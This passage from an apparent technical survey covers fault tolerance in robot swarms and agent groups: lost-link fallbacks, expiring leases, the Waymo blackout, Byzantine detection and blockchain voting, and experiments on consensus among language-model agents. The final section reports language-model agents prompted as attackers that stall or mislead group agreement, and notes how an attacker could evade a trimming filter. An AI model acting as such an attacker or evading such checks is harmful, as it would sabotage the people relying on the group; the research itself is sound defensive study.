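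The circle around B is slightly too large, because a two-wheeled robot has to turn before it can move sideways. If B can turn by at most one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, then in half a second it can travel 0.5 metres forwards but only 0.12 metres to the side. The exact set of points B can reach has an awkward shape that takes a lot of computation to check, so Mayya and Egerstedt enclose it in an ellipse. The ellipse always contains the whole set, so any error makes a robot stop too early rather than too late. After about two seconds, the ellipse becomes the circle used in the example.

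The two robots can't be in the same place before the horizon runs out, because the other robot must be inside its ellipse and the cut-off robot is outside it. This holds even if the other robot has also lost contact or an attacker is driving it, as long as the computer had that robot's correct position and the robot can't exceed its speed limit. Once the horizon runs out, the cut-off robot stops and the others have to steer around it, which a robot driven by an attacker may not do. The calculation also leaves out walls and people, and it treats robots as points, so a real system needs a margin for their size.

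In a simulation with six robots, two lost contact for 5.2 seconds. The method kept them moving, whereas they stopped abruptly without it. Mayya and Egerstedt then tested it on four small wheeled robots patrolling a U-shaped corridor. One robot lost contact 9 seconds into the run, followed its last command until second 14, and stopped. In a later failure, contact returned before the horizon ran out, so the robot did not have to stop. These tests show individual failures and don't measure a collision rate, so the argument that the method is safe depends on the proof.

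### Planning around late messages

Drones that plan their own routes can collide if they learn of each other's plans too late. *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022) deals with this without a central computer. A drone that has worked out a new route announces it but stays on its current route for a waiting period, the *delay check*, so that conflicting announcements have time to arrive. If one arrives, the drone drops the new route and keeps the old one. It broadcasts both routes, so the others can avoid whichever it ends up flying.

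In simulations and flight tests, the planner generated collision-free routes 100% of the time, more often than the existing planners Kondo and colleagues compared it with. A later version, described in *Robust MADER* (2023), also handles moving obstacles. According to that paper, many of the best decentralised drone planners either ignore message delays or do not state their assumptions about them.

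The delay check has to last at least as long as the slowest message takes to arrive. During a partition, a warning may take minutes or never arrive, so hearing nothing no longer means that the new route is clear. A drone could instead avoid every place where the others might be, but that area grows as the silence continues and eventually leaves the drone no room to fly.

### Stopping, returning or carrying on

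Some machines have no useful fallback. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes military drones and ground robots that depend on a constant link to a human operator. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most fall out of the sky or drift off course. Designers who plan for a lost link have four main options.

| Fallback | Works well when | Dangerous when |
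|---|---|---|
| Stop | the agent is out of the way and can stay there | it blocks others, is in the air, or is halfway through a change |
| Return to base or to the last place with contact | the route back is known and clear | the route has changed, the battery is low, or many agents return at once |
| Continue the task | the gap is short and nobody else will change the plan | someone has cancelled the job or given it to another agent |
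| Continue in a reduced form | the harmless parts of the job are easy to separate from the risky ones | the designer misjudged which parts are harmless, or the gap lasts too long |

The best choice can change within a single job. A hospital robot that loses contact in a lift doorway should clear the doorway before it stops. If it is carrying medicine, it might continue with a reduced task, finishing that delivery but taking no new jobs. This is still risky if the doctor has since cancelled the order, so the designer might let the robot bring the medicine to the ward but not hand it over until a nurse confirms the order.

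Software agents have similar options. A program that pays invoices could keep checking them and preparing payments without sending money. Stopping it is usually harmless, unless it has recorded a payment as sent but not yet sent it. The equivalent of returning to base would be undoing the unfinished change and restoring the last consistent record.

A fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. For example, a drone can't use satellite navigation to fly home if the jamming that cut its radio link also blocked its satellite signal.

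### The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

A fallback that is safe for one agent can do harm when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it goes ahead. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its cars got through 7,000 dark signals. Waymo also said that the power cut caused a spike in confirmation requests, which delayed the company's response to stalled cars.

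The city's transport authority, SFCTA, put the number of stalled Waymo cars at more than 1,500, some at dark junctions and others in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that the cars blocked main roads and that at least one city official said they obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo acknowledged in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that some cars had stopped for longer than usual and added to the gridlock. It suspended the service that evening and resumed it a day later.

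Waymo said that replies came too slowly because too many cars had sent requests at once. It did not mention cars losing their connection, but a car that waits for a late reply blocks the road just as a disconnected one would.

Queues like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they handle 40 a minute. If 100 cars ask for help every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The same operators could easily handle the cars if they needed help at different times, but a power cut affects all the cars at once.

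Waymo promised software that gets its cars across such junctions more decisively, better emergency procedures and more work with first responders, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). A California regulator was also looking into the stalled cars. More decisive cars will block fewer roads, but there will be fewer chances to correct them when they misread a junction. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to get help. They need a limit on how long they wait for a reply and something safe to do if none comes,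 such as pulling over to the kerb.

### Permission that expires

Supervisors usually want to be able to stop their agents, but a stop order is a message, so it can't cross a partition. A supervisor who hears nothing back can't tell whether the order arrived, as in the two generals problem.

Under a *lease*, an agent may act only until its permission expires, rather than until someone tells it to stop. To keep acting, it has to ask for more time before then. If the supervisor refuses or the link fails, the agent stops by itself when the lease runs out. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep temporary copies of shared files. Mayya and Egerstedt's commands expire in much the same way, but the robots' positions and speeds determine the time limit, whereas a designer chooses the length of a lease.

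Leases can also ensure that only one agent has a job at a time. The issuer waits until the first agent's lease has certainly expired, and then gives the job to another. For this to work, the agent must never believe that its lease is still valid after the issuer has concluded that it is over. Two rules guarantee this without requiring the clocks to show the same time:

- The agent counts from the moment it *asked* for the lease.
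- The issuer counts from the moment it *granted* the lease, and waits slightly longer to allow for differences in how fast the clocks run.

The agent always asks before the issuer grants, so its count starts first, however slow the messages are. Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds and the two clocks' speeds may differ by 1%. If the issuer's clock is the faster one, it will show 60.6 seconds when the agent's shows 60, so the issuer has to wait at least

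60 × 1.01 = 60.6 seconds.

If each clock may instead run up to 1% fast or slow relative to true time, the wait rises to 60 × 1.01/0.99 ≈ 61.2 seconds, because one clock could be fast while the other is slow.

Suppose the agent asks for a lease at second 0, the issuer grants it at second 2, and the reply arrives at second 5. If both clocks run correctly, the agent stops at second 60 and the issuer gives the job to another agent at second 62.6 at the earliest. If the first agent had counted from when the reply arrived, it would have stopped at second 65, and two agents could both have had the job for up to 2.4 seconds. Each reply also has to identify the request it answers. Otherwise, the agent could mistake a late reply to an old request for the reply to a new one and count from the wrong moment.

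Short leases stop an agent sooner but make it more sensitive to brief interruptions. If an agent with a 60-second lease asks for a renewal after 20 seconds and again after 40, it can lose either request and keep working. Reaching a safe state also takes time, so a drone that needs 15 seconds to land has to start descending 15 seconds before its lease runs out.

Leases would partly solve the hospital's problem with the medicine. Suppose a trustworthy computer in the second wing issues the leases, and agent 3 is cut off in the first. The computer can wait 60.6 seconds, by which time agent 3 must have stopped working on the job, and then give it to agent 5. But agent 3 may have delivered the dose after 50 seconds and been unable to report it, so the patient could still get two doses. A lease prevents two agents from doing the same job at the same time, but someone still has to check at the bedside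 whether the first agent finished.

A compromised issuer could lease the same job to two agents at once. To prevent this, the seven robots could require signatures from five members for every lease. An honest robot that signs for agent 3 then refuses to sign for anyone else until its own 60.6 seconds are over. As with the quorum of five votes, this rules out two valid leases for the same job, but neither wing can renew a lease in the clean split. The honest robots then stop as their leases run out, so each needs a fallback for when its lease ends.

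### When an agent ignores the expiry

A lease only works if the agent stops when the lease expires, and a compromised agent can keep going. An honest agent can also overrun its lease by accident. If a language-model agent checks its lease with one second left and then waits eight seconds for the model to reply, it may act seven seconds after the lease expires.

The protection is stronger if the resource the agent needs enforces the lease. A medicine cabinet could open only for a robot with a valid lease, and a payment service could reject a program's access key once it expires. The cabinet can do this even when it is cut off from the issuer, because it can check the lease's signature and expiry time by itself. This requires the cabinet's clock to be roughly correct, which the agent's and issuer's clocks did not have to be. A cabinet that grants its own leases doesn't need the correct time,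 because it only has to measure how long ago it granted each one.

A robot's movement can have a similar safeguard. A separate timer can cut power to the wheels unless it keeps receiving signed renewals. The robot's main software must not be able to change or bypass the timer. On a drone, the timer would have to trigger a landing instead, because cutting the power would make the drone fall.

Even so, a compromised agent can do anything its permission allows until the lease runs out, and it can keep getting renewals as long as it appears to behave normally. It can also use a valid lease to start something that takes effect later, such as a payment scheduled for the next day. To prevent this, the payment service would have to check the lease again when it sends the money. Nothing can enforce a lease on a resource that no one controls, such as an open corridor that the robot blocks.

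### A military rule on lost links

For armed systems, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets limits that resemble a lease. A weapon system must complete its attack within a time frame and geographic area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. The rule doesn't require a weapon that is still within its limits to stop just because the link has failed.

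The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves during "degraded or lost communications". Semi-autonomous weapons are designed to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. The 2023 version omits this clause, but it lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

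*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) points out that the limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, which limited only the duration of an attack. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the wording had become softer in one respect, because testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons meet these requirements but now only have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

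Senior officials check the limits on time and area before they approve certain autonomous weapons for development, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so the rules may change more often.

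## How do robot swarms find and exclude compromised members?

Leases and fallbacks limit what an agent can do while it is out of contact, but a compromised robot is still a member of the group when contact returns. Filters such as W-MSR don't remove it either. They discard the most extreme values at every step for as long as the group operates, and the designer has to guess the number of attackers, *F*, in advance.

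A high guess for *F* can stop a large swarm from working. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) simulated 200 honest robots following a moving target while 100 compromised robots reported false sightings. With *F* set to 100, W-MSR kept the false sightings out, but true sightings could not spread either, because the robots had too few neighbours and too few of them saw the target at once. With *F* set to 15, part of the swarm tracked the target, but the false sightings misled robots that had more than 15 compromised neighbours.

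Excluding the attackers would be better, but each robot sees little of what the others do. Membership may also be open, with robots from several owners joining and leaving during the work. An attacker can then use one robot to register many identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. If three of the seven identities in the hospital's voting group belong to the same compromised robot, that robot alone exceeds the limit of two. Signatures don't prevent this, because each false identity can have a valid key.

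### Accusing robots of impossible claims

Wardega and colleagues rule out Sybil attacks by assuming a closed swarm, in which a trusted authority gives each robot one identity before it sets out. Under their method, the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol, robots accuse each other of reporting things that can't be true. In the tracking task, each report gives the observer's identity and the time and place of the sighting. A robot that receives it accuses the observer in any of four cases:

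- The report would have had to travel faster than messages can move through the network.
- The target would still have to be within the robot's view, but the robot doesn't see it.
- The robot sees the target in a place it could not have reached since the reported sighting.
- Two reports from the same observer imply that the target moved faster than it can.

These rules allow for stale information. Suppose the target moves at up to 1 metre per second, and a report placed it at a loading dock 10 seconds ago. It could have moved up to 10 metres since then, so a robot that now sees it 8 metres from the dock makes no accusation, but a robot that sees it 30 metres away would make one.

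Robots sign their accusations and pass them on to every robot they meet. A compromised robot can accuse an honest one, but if honest robots never make false accusations, at least one of the two robots involved must be compromised. Each robot therefore selects the largest possible set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, called a *maximum matching*, and blocks both robots in every selected pair.

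Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, of which 1 and 6 are compromised. Robot 3 sees the target and accuses both of them. Robot 0 travels to the location robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 accuses robot 6 for the same reason. One maximum matching consists of the pairs 0–1 and 3–6, so the swarm blocks those four robots. Robots 0 and 3 are honest, but they can still follow the target and forward messages, because blocking only makes the others ignore their sightings.

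The matching limits the damage from false accusations. Every selected pair contains at least one compromised robot, and no robot appears twice, so *f* compromised robots can produce at most *f* pairs and get at most *f* honest robots blocked. If an attacker accuses ten honest robots, its accusations can get only one of them blocked, and the attacker is blocked too.

To block all the attackers, the swarm needs enough witnesses. For every set *S* of compromised robots, the accusations have to satisfy

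|*S*| ≤ |*N*(*S*)|,

where *N*(*S*) is the set of honest robots that share an accusation with some member of *S*. This is known as Hall's marriage condition. When it holds, every maximum matching pairs each attacker with a different honest robot. Three attackers that only two honest robots have ever caught lying do not meet it, so one of the three may escape.

The accusations also have to reach every honest robot, even if the compromised ones refuse to forward them. The links don't all have to work at once, because robots repeat each message several times as they move. During a long partition, the two sides may have different blocklists. A robot still blocks every attacker if the accusations it has received satisfy Hall's condition by themselves.

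Wardega and colleagues tested the protocol on three tasks, all in simulation.

| Task | Honest robots | Compromised robots | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a moving target | 200 | 100 | reported false sightings |
| Synchronise clocks | 100 | 45 | announced a time 1,000 steps too late |
| Work out their own positions | 120 | 50 | gave false reference positions, up to 20 metres off in each direction |

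In the first two tasks, the honest robots had blocked all the attackers by about step 400, and their errors then became small. Errors also returned to normal in the third task once the attackers were blocked, but until then the attackers could push the honest robots' clocks forward by the full 1,000 steps. W-MSR is meant to keep false values out from the start, whereas a blocklist takes effect only after some robots have detected the attacker. That may be too late if a false message can cause a collision. The experiments measured errors and time steps, but not bandwidth or memory.

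The weakest assumption is that honest robots never make mistaken accusations. A robot with a dirty camera could fail to see a nearby target and accuse the honest robot that reported it. Both could then be blocked, although neither is compromised, and the limit on how many honest robots can be blocked would no longer hold. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Evidence from radio signals and movement

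A swarm without a trusted authority needs another way to tell whether two identities belong to different robots. Radio signals can help because they reflect off walls and furniture and reach a receiver from several directions at different strengths, in a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is. If five identities keep producing the same pattern, they probably share one radio. Wardega and colleagues credit Stephanie Gil and co-authors with first using signals between robots to detect Sybil identities, in 2017. In 2021, Gil and other colleagues applied the technique to robots that move as a flock.

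A receiver can compare signals on its own, so a network partition doesn't prevent the check. But two honest robots side by side may produce similar patterns, and an attacker that controls five separate robots would pass. The check tests only whether identities belong to separate robots, so the swarm still needs a way to judge what those robots report.

A robot's movement can also reveal that it is an attacker. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studied robots that watch over an area by spreading out evenly. Each moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. An attacker can take control of a spot by heading for it, because the other robots then move away. Some of the simulated attackers drove straight to their target. Others behaved normally at first and then approached in small steps, or broadcast false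 positions until they arrived.

Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network only on simulations of normal behaviour, so they didn't have to predict what an attacker would do. The network estimates how likely each movement is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. Their best detection rule caught at least 80% of each of five types of attacker and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. Tests on real robots gave similar results.

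Those error rates are too high for automatic exclusion when attackers are rare. In a swarm of 100 robots with five attackers, the rule could catch four attackers but also flag four honest robots. An operator would need more evidence before removing a robot.

### Making robots pay to report

A third approach keeps the evidence in a *blockchain*, a shared record in which each new block of entries contains a code computed from the previous block, so altering an old entry invalidates every later block. Each robot stores a copy of the blockchain and runs a *smart contract*, a program contained in it. Because all the robots run this program on the same entries, they get the same result without a central computer.

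*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) tested the use of a blockchain in simulation, with robots that had to make a collective decision. *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi, 2022) criticised this approach because messages were 40 times larger than with the ordinary method, agreement took longer, and creating blocks required more computation than small robots can easily provide.

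*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a later version that needs much less computation and runs on real robots. It uses *proof of authority*, in which robots approved in advance sign the blocks. The robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. They could exchange data only within 10 centimetres of each other, which also kept distant attackers out.

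Reporting an estimate costs tokens, a digital currency that the smart contract manages:

1. Every robot can claim 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This basic income lets all of them take part at first, but the payments soon become rare.
2. A robot stakes 40 tokens each time it reports an estimate.
3. Once as many reports have come in as there are robots, the contract rejects those too far from the swarm's current estimate. The average of the rest becomes the new estimate.
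4. Robots with accepted reports get their stakes back and share the stakes of the rejected ones.

Suppose 16 robots report and the contract rejects three of the reports. Those three robots lose 120 tokens in total. The other 13 each get back their 40 tokens and about 9.2 more. A robot that keeps sending bad estimates soon has too few tokens to report.

In trials with 24 real robots, up to nine were compromised and always reported that no tiles were white. With nine compromised (37.5% of the swarm), the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. With a quarter compromised, the error was below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for a plain average of the reports. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them compromised, the error stayed below 3 points. Going from 8 to 120 robots less than doubled the time they took to agree. The method also worked when eight robots shared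 a large arena and were out of contact most of the time, though they took longer.

The costs were modest for small, cheap robots.

| Resource | Cost per robot | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 2.1 kilobytes per second on average | 120 simulated robots, 10 hours |
| Storage | 73.6 megabytes | 120 simulated robots, 10 hours |
| Processor | 26% of capacity | 8 real robots, 1 hour |
| Memory | up to 15.8% of capacity | 8 real robots, 1 hour |
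| Time | at least 15 seconds between blocks | all |

The 15-second interval makes the ledger too slow for steering or avoiding collisions. Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots could make urgent decisions locally and use the contract for decisions that most need protection from attackers.

### When the agreed answer is wrong

A blockchain shows what the robots reported and how the contract combined it, but the result can still be false. The contract in the token economy rewards reports that are close to the current estimate. An attacker can read both the estimate and the reward rule, and adjust its false reports to earn the reward.

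In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm whose contract rejected any report more than ten points from the swarm's average. Attackers always reported nine points below the average, so the contract accepted their reports and the estimate drifted towards zero. In another simulation, four of the eight robots were compromised from the start and pulled the estimate down early. Honest robots that joined later looked like the outliers, and the swarm never recovered.

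*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes a similar problem in robots that jointly train a machine-learning model. Attackers that followed the current training trend consistently earned more tokens than honest robots, especially when there were three or more attackers. The attackers could later spend those tokens to manipulate the model.

Strobel and colleagues expected such attacks, but argue that the attackers could probably shift the estimate only slightly while honest robots are in the majority. They suggest that each robot could first send a code computed from its estimate, and reveal the estimate only after enough robots had sent their codes. Attackers could then no longer copy or adjust to the other reports in that round. But they would still know the previous round's average, which is all they need to stay just inside the limit.

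The rule can also penalize a robot for a correct report. If only one robot has driven past a gas leak, its report is true but far from everyone else's, so it loses its stake. The Decentralized Blocklist Protocol handles this case better, because one robot's honest report can spread through the swarm unless it contradicts something another robot has observed.

In *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), robots check unusual claims by going to look. The system builds on a contract that Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) designed for reaching agreement on many kinds of observation. Twelve real robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the colour of the one panel out of three that was tagged "valuable". When a robot reported a panel, the contract either grouped the report with similar ones or opened a new proposal. Other robots then searched for up to 100 seconds at a time for a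 matching panel and voted on whether it was valuable.

Each vote counts in proportion to the robot's tokens, which serve as its reputation. A proposal is settled by the contract once the stakes on it exceed two-thirds of what all the robots together could stake. The majority gets its stakes back and shares those of the losing side, so attackers that lie lose influence. The majority also receives newly created tokens, which reduce the relative weight of robots that did not vote, including attackers that stay silent.

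Up to four of the twelve robots attacked by voting falsely, by staying silent, by combining the two, or by blocking other robots' view of the panels. In 200 trials totaling about 22 hours, they never caused a wrong agreement. With one or two attackers, agreement took less than 50% longer, but three or four slowed it down sharply. Physical attacks were especially hard to punish, because a robot that blocks a panel with its body leaves no false message on the ledger.

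In longer simulations with four attackers, the average time to agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements, as the attackers lost their tokens. The number of reports needed fell from 22 to 13. But in 5 of the 400 simulated trials, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Four attackers out of twelve robots is the most the design can tolerate, so a mistake by a single honest robot could tip an early vote and cause the system to take tokens from honest robots instead of attackers.

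Penalising silence also causes a problem when contact is intermittent, because the contract can't distinguish an attacker that refuses to vote from an honest robot behind a wall. Suppose the twelve robots start with 100 tokens each, and each agreement creates 400 new ones, as in most of the trials. Three honest robots are cut off during five agreements, while the other nine share the new tokens equally. Each missing robot's share of the total falls from 8.3% to 3.1%. If four of the nine are attackers that vote honestly during this time, their combined share rises from 33% to 40%, which is more than the system can tolerate if they then start lying.

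### Two groups, two records

Proof of authority normally stops a small group from keeping the blockchain growing on its own. With 24 robots, each may sign only one of any 13 consecutive blocks, so the chain needs at least 13 robots to keep growing. A cut-off group of eight can add at most eight blocks. When contact returns, the robots compare the two versions of the chain and keep the one with the greater total weight. A block has weight 2 if the robot whose turn it was signed it, and weight 1 if another robot did. Entries that appear only in the abandoned version no longer count unless the robots submit them again.

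This protection fails if attackers can reach both sides of a partition. Suppose six of the 24 robots are compromised, and the 18 honest ones split into two groups of nine. The attackers can sign blocks for both groups, giving each 15 signers, so both chains keep growing. The hospital's double delivery under a quorum of four was the same failure on a smaller scale. A smart contract with a stricter rule limits the damage. Swarm Oracle's two-thirds rule requires more than 16 robots' worth of stake, so 15 robots with equal stakes could not decide anything.

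Some ledgers are designed to let both sides of a partition keep adding entries. *SwarmDAG* (Tran, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2019) describes one for swarms that lose contact because of obstacles or because their task requires them to separate. It replaces the chain with a *directed acyclic graph*, in which an entry can follow several earlier entries instead of just one. Each group extends its own branch during the partition. When the groups meet, a new entry can refer to the ends of both branches, so the robots can keep both records. The design also uses *extended virtual synchrony*, which ensures that robots in the same group agree on who belongs to it and which messages they have handled.

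In the hospital, this would preserve both wings' lists of completed deliveries. But as with other records that merge without a vote, it would reveal a double delivery only after it had happened.

A small group's record is also easier to corrupt. A vote needs at least four robots to tolerate one compromised robot. If each wing held its own votes, the first would have four robots and the second only three, with one compromised robot in each. Merging the records would bring the second wing's false entries into the shared ledger. A designer could mark entries from such a small group as provisional until enough robots from the whole fleet had confirmed them.

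In *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems*, Keramat, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2022) connected ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, to IOTA, another ledger that supports graph-shaped records. Pacheco and colleagues, who use an ordinary blockchain, argue that graph-based ledgers lack a blockchain's guarantees of security and agreement, and that nobody has yet demonstrated their other possible advantages in practice. The trials with 12 and 24 real robots all used ordinary blockchains, so they don't show how well a merged ledger works.

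### Letting strangers join

The token economy and Swarm Oracle started with a fixed list of members. Zakir and colleagues let robots join during the task and allowed existing members to expel them. Their swarm is a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, a group whose members vote under rules that a smart contract enforces.

Each robot privately judges which others look compromised. The contract opens a vote lasting five blocks when at least half of the eligible voters, and no fewer than five, call for a removal. Each voter submits a list of suspects, and the contract removes any robot named on at least half of the lists and on no fewer than five. A cut-off group with only four voters therefore can't expel anyone. Founding members can vote from the start, but newcomers must first contribute a set number of valid estimates. Zakir and colleagues compared probation periods of one and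 ten estimates.

The hardest test began with 12 honest robots and added only attackers, including two more each time the swarm removed a robot. With the longer probation, the attackers' share of the swarm rose as high as 80%, but most of them could not yet vote, so the honest minority was able to expel them. Their share fell below a third in the final 15 minutes, when no new attackers arrived. With the shorter probation, the attackers gained votes early and expelled honest robots instead, and their share rose as high as 100%. Only founding members could sign blocks, so removing honest founders could also stall the chain and prevent further votes.

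Voting also removed some honest robots. The white tiles lay in two corners of the arena, so honest robots that had explored different areas could report very different estimates. The detection rule also treated near-identical estimates from three or more robots as a sign of collusion, although honest estimates become similar as the swarm approaches the right answer. In another test, the swarm began with four attackers among its 12 members, and half of the newcomers were compromised. When the attackers reported false estimates close to the average, they remained about a third of the swarm, but the swarm's estimate stayed within five points of the truth.

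Zakir and colleagues ran each setting ten times in simulation and ran four trials with real robots, one for each combination of attacker type and probation period. The real-robot trials began with eight robots and allowed up to 24, and the numbers of robots and attackers changed in much the same way as in simulation. Keeping the detection rules private is meant to stop attackers from learning how to avoid them. The experiments did not fully test this, because all the honest robots used the same rule.

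The protection against Sybil attacks depends on admitting newcomers slowly. In the experiments, robots joined two or three at a time, and only on a fixed schedule or after a removal. An attacker who could register identities freely might add them faster than the swarm could vote them out. Probation would slow the attacker down, but one robot could submit plausible estimates under ten names and eventually gain ten votes. Comparing radio signals could reveal that the ten names share a transmitter, but Zakir and colleagues did not include such a check.

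## Can groups of language-model agents reach agreement?

The robots in the swarm trials followed voting rules that their designers had programmed. Designers of language-model agents often write only a prompt that describes the task and tells the agents to reach agreement, leaving the model to work out how. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents can reach agreement this way.

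### Settling on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents one of the simplest possible agreement problems. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers. The agents have no reason to prefer one number to another. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent proposes a number and sends it to all the others with a short explanation.
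2. After reading the proposals, every agent votes to stop or to continue.
3. The game ends if at least two-thirds of all agents have voted to stop. Otherwise a new round begins, up to a limit of 50.

The result is valid if all honest agents hold the same number when the game stops and that number was one of their starting numbers. Every message arrives on time, so without attackers an ordinary program could solve the problem after one exchange of messages, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

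The agents used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models that are small by 2026 standards, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without attackers ended in valid agreement.

| Runs without attackers | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns that there may be traitors | 59.1% |
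| Qwen3-14B, prompt says that everyone is honest | 75.4% |

The larger model did much better, so some of these failures may disappear as models improve. Warning agents about traitors reduced agreement even though there were none, and the warned groups took about twice as long to converge.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. These attackers were weaker than the Byzantine members of the classical theory. They could propose any number and give misleading reasons, but they had to send the same message to everyone and could not block messages or invent identities. Even so, a single attacker made the success rate collapse. Most of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit, which distributed computing calls a loss of liveness. Few ended with the group accepting a wrong number, which would be a loss of safety.

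The game's design helps explain this. According to their prompt, the attackers would win if the honest agents failed to agree before the deadline, so they could win by stalling and had no particular number to push. The voting rule also made stalling easy. With four attackers among twelve agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the attackers vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The low number of corrupted results is therefore weak evidence that these agents would resist an attacker who wanted a particular outcome.

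### When agents know that they can't see everything

Information about the group can discourage cooperation in other ways. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a game called the Stag Hunt. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3 points. An agent that hunts the stag gets 10 points if all four do so, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one word to the others.

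In one version, each agent received messages from only two of the other three. When the prompt explained this restriction, all four agents hunted the stag in only 5% of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention it, they did so in every round. The same messages were missing in both cases, so knowing about the restriction seems to have caused the drop in coordination. But the second prompt also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realised that they weren't hearing from everyone.

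Those results come from four open models released in 2024. Groups that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cooperated almost every time when the prompt did not mention the restriction.

This is a problem for a group with intermittent contact, because agents that know they are missing messages may stop cooperating even when cooperation would be safe. Hiding a partition from them is also dangerous, because they may take silence for consent or give a cut-off agent's job to another agent. A fixed quorum avoids relying on each model's judgement of how much missing information is too much.

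### Trimming the proposals first

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a filter from control theory could help a group of language-model agents agree. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, 15 honest agents and a varying number of attackers exchanged proposed numbers between 0 and 50 for a fixed number of rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number, whatever it was.

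With 15 honest agents, the classical condition *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, where *N* is the total number of agents and *B* the number of attackers, allows up to seven attackers. The agents often failed with far fewer. Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of ordinary code that sorted the incoming proposals and removed the *B* highest and *B* lowest before the model saw them. This filter raised the success rate to about 100%. It is a simpler relative of W-MSR, which compares each neighbour's value with the agent's own. A smaller series, with ten trials per setting, roughly indicates the size of the difference.

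| Attackers | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | not used |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to tell whether two attackers really did more damage than four, but the effect of the filter is clear. In another series, giving the unfiltered agents 20 or 30 rounds instead of ten did not help them against six or nine attackers.

The failures without a filter are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a working algorithm exists whenever *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. A group trying to agree won't necessarily behave like that algorithm. Each agent was prompted to move "toward the bulk of the other proposals", and two agents can read the same list and pick different numbers in the middle of it.

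The filter also kept working with more than seven attackers. This is consistent with the theorem too, which implies only that some attack can succeed beyond that point. The attackers in this experiment were not using the best one. Some were prompted to propose numbers near 0 and others numbers near 50. If the honest proposals lie between 20 and 30, a filter that removes the extremes will always catch such attackers. The attackers also didn't know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

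The attackers also sent the same number to every agent, which makes them malicious rather than Byzantine, so the looser 2*F* + 1 condition for fully connected groups applies. Under that condition, 15 honest agents with a suitable rule could withstand up to 14 attackers.

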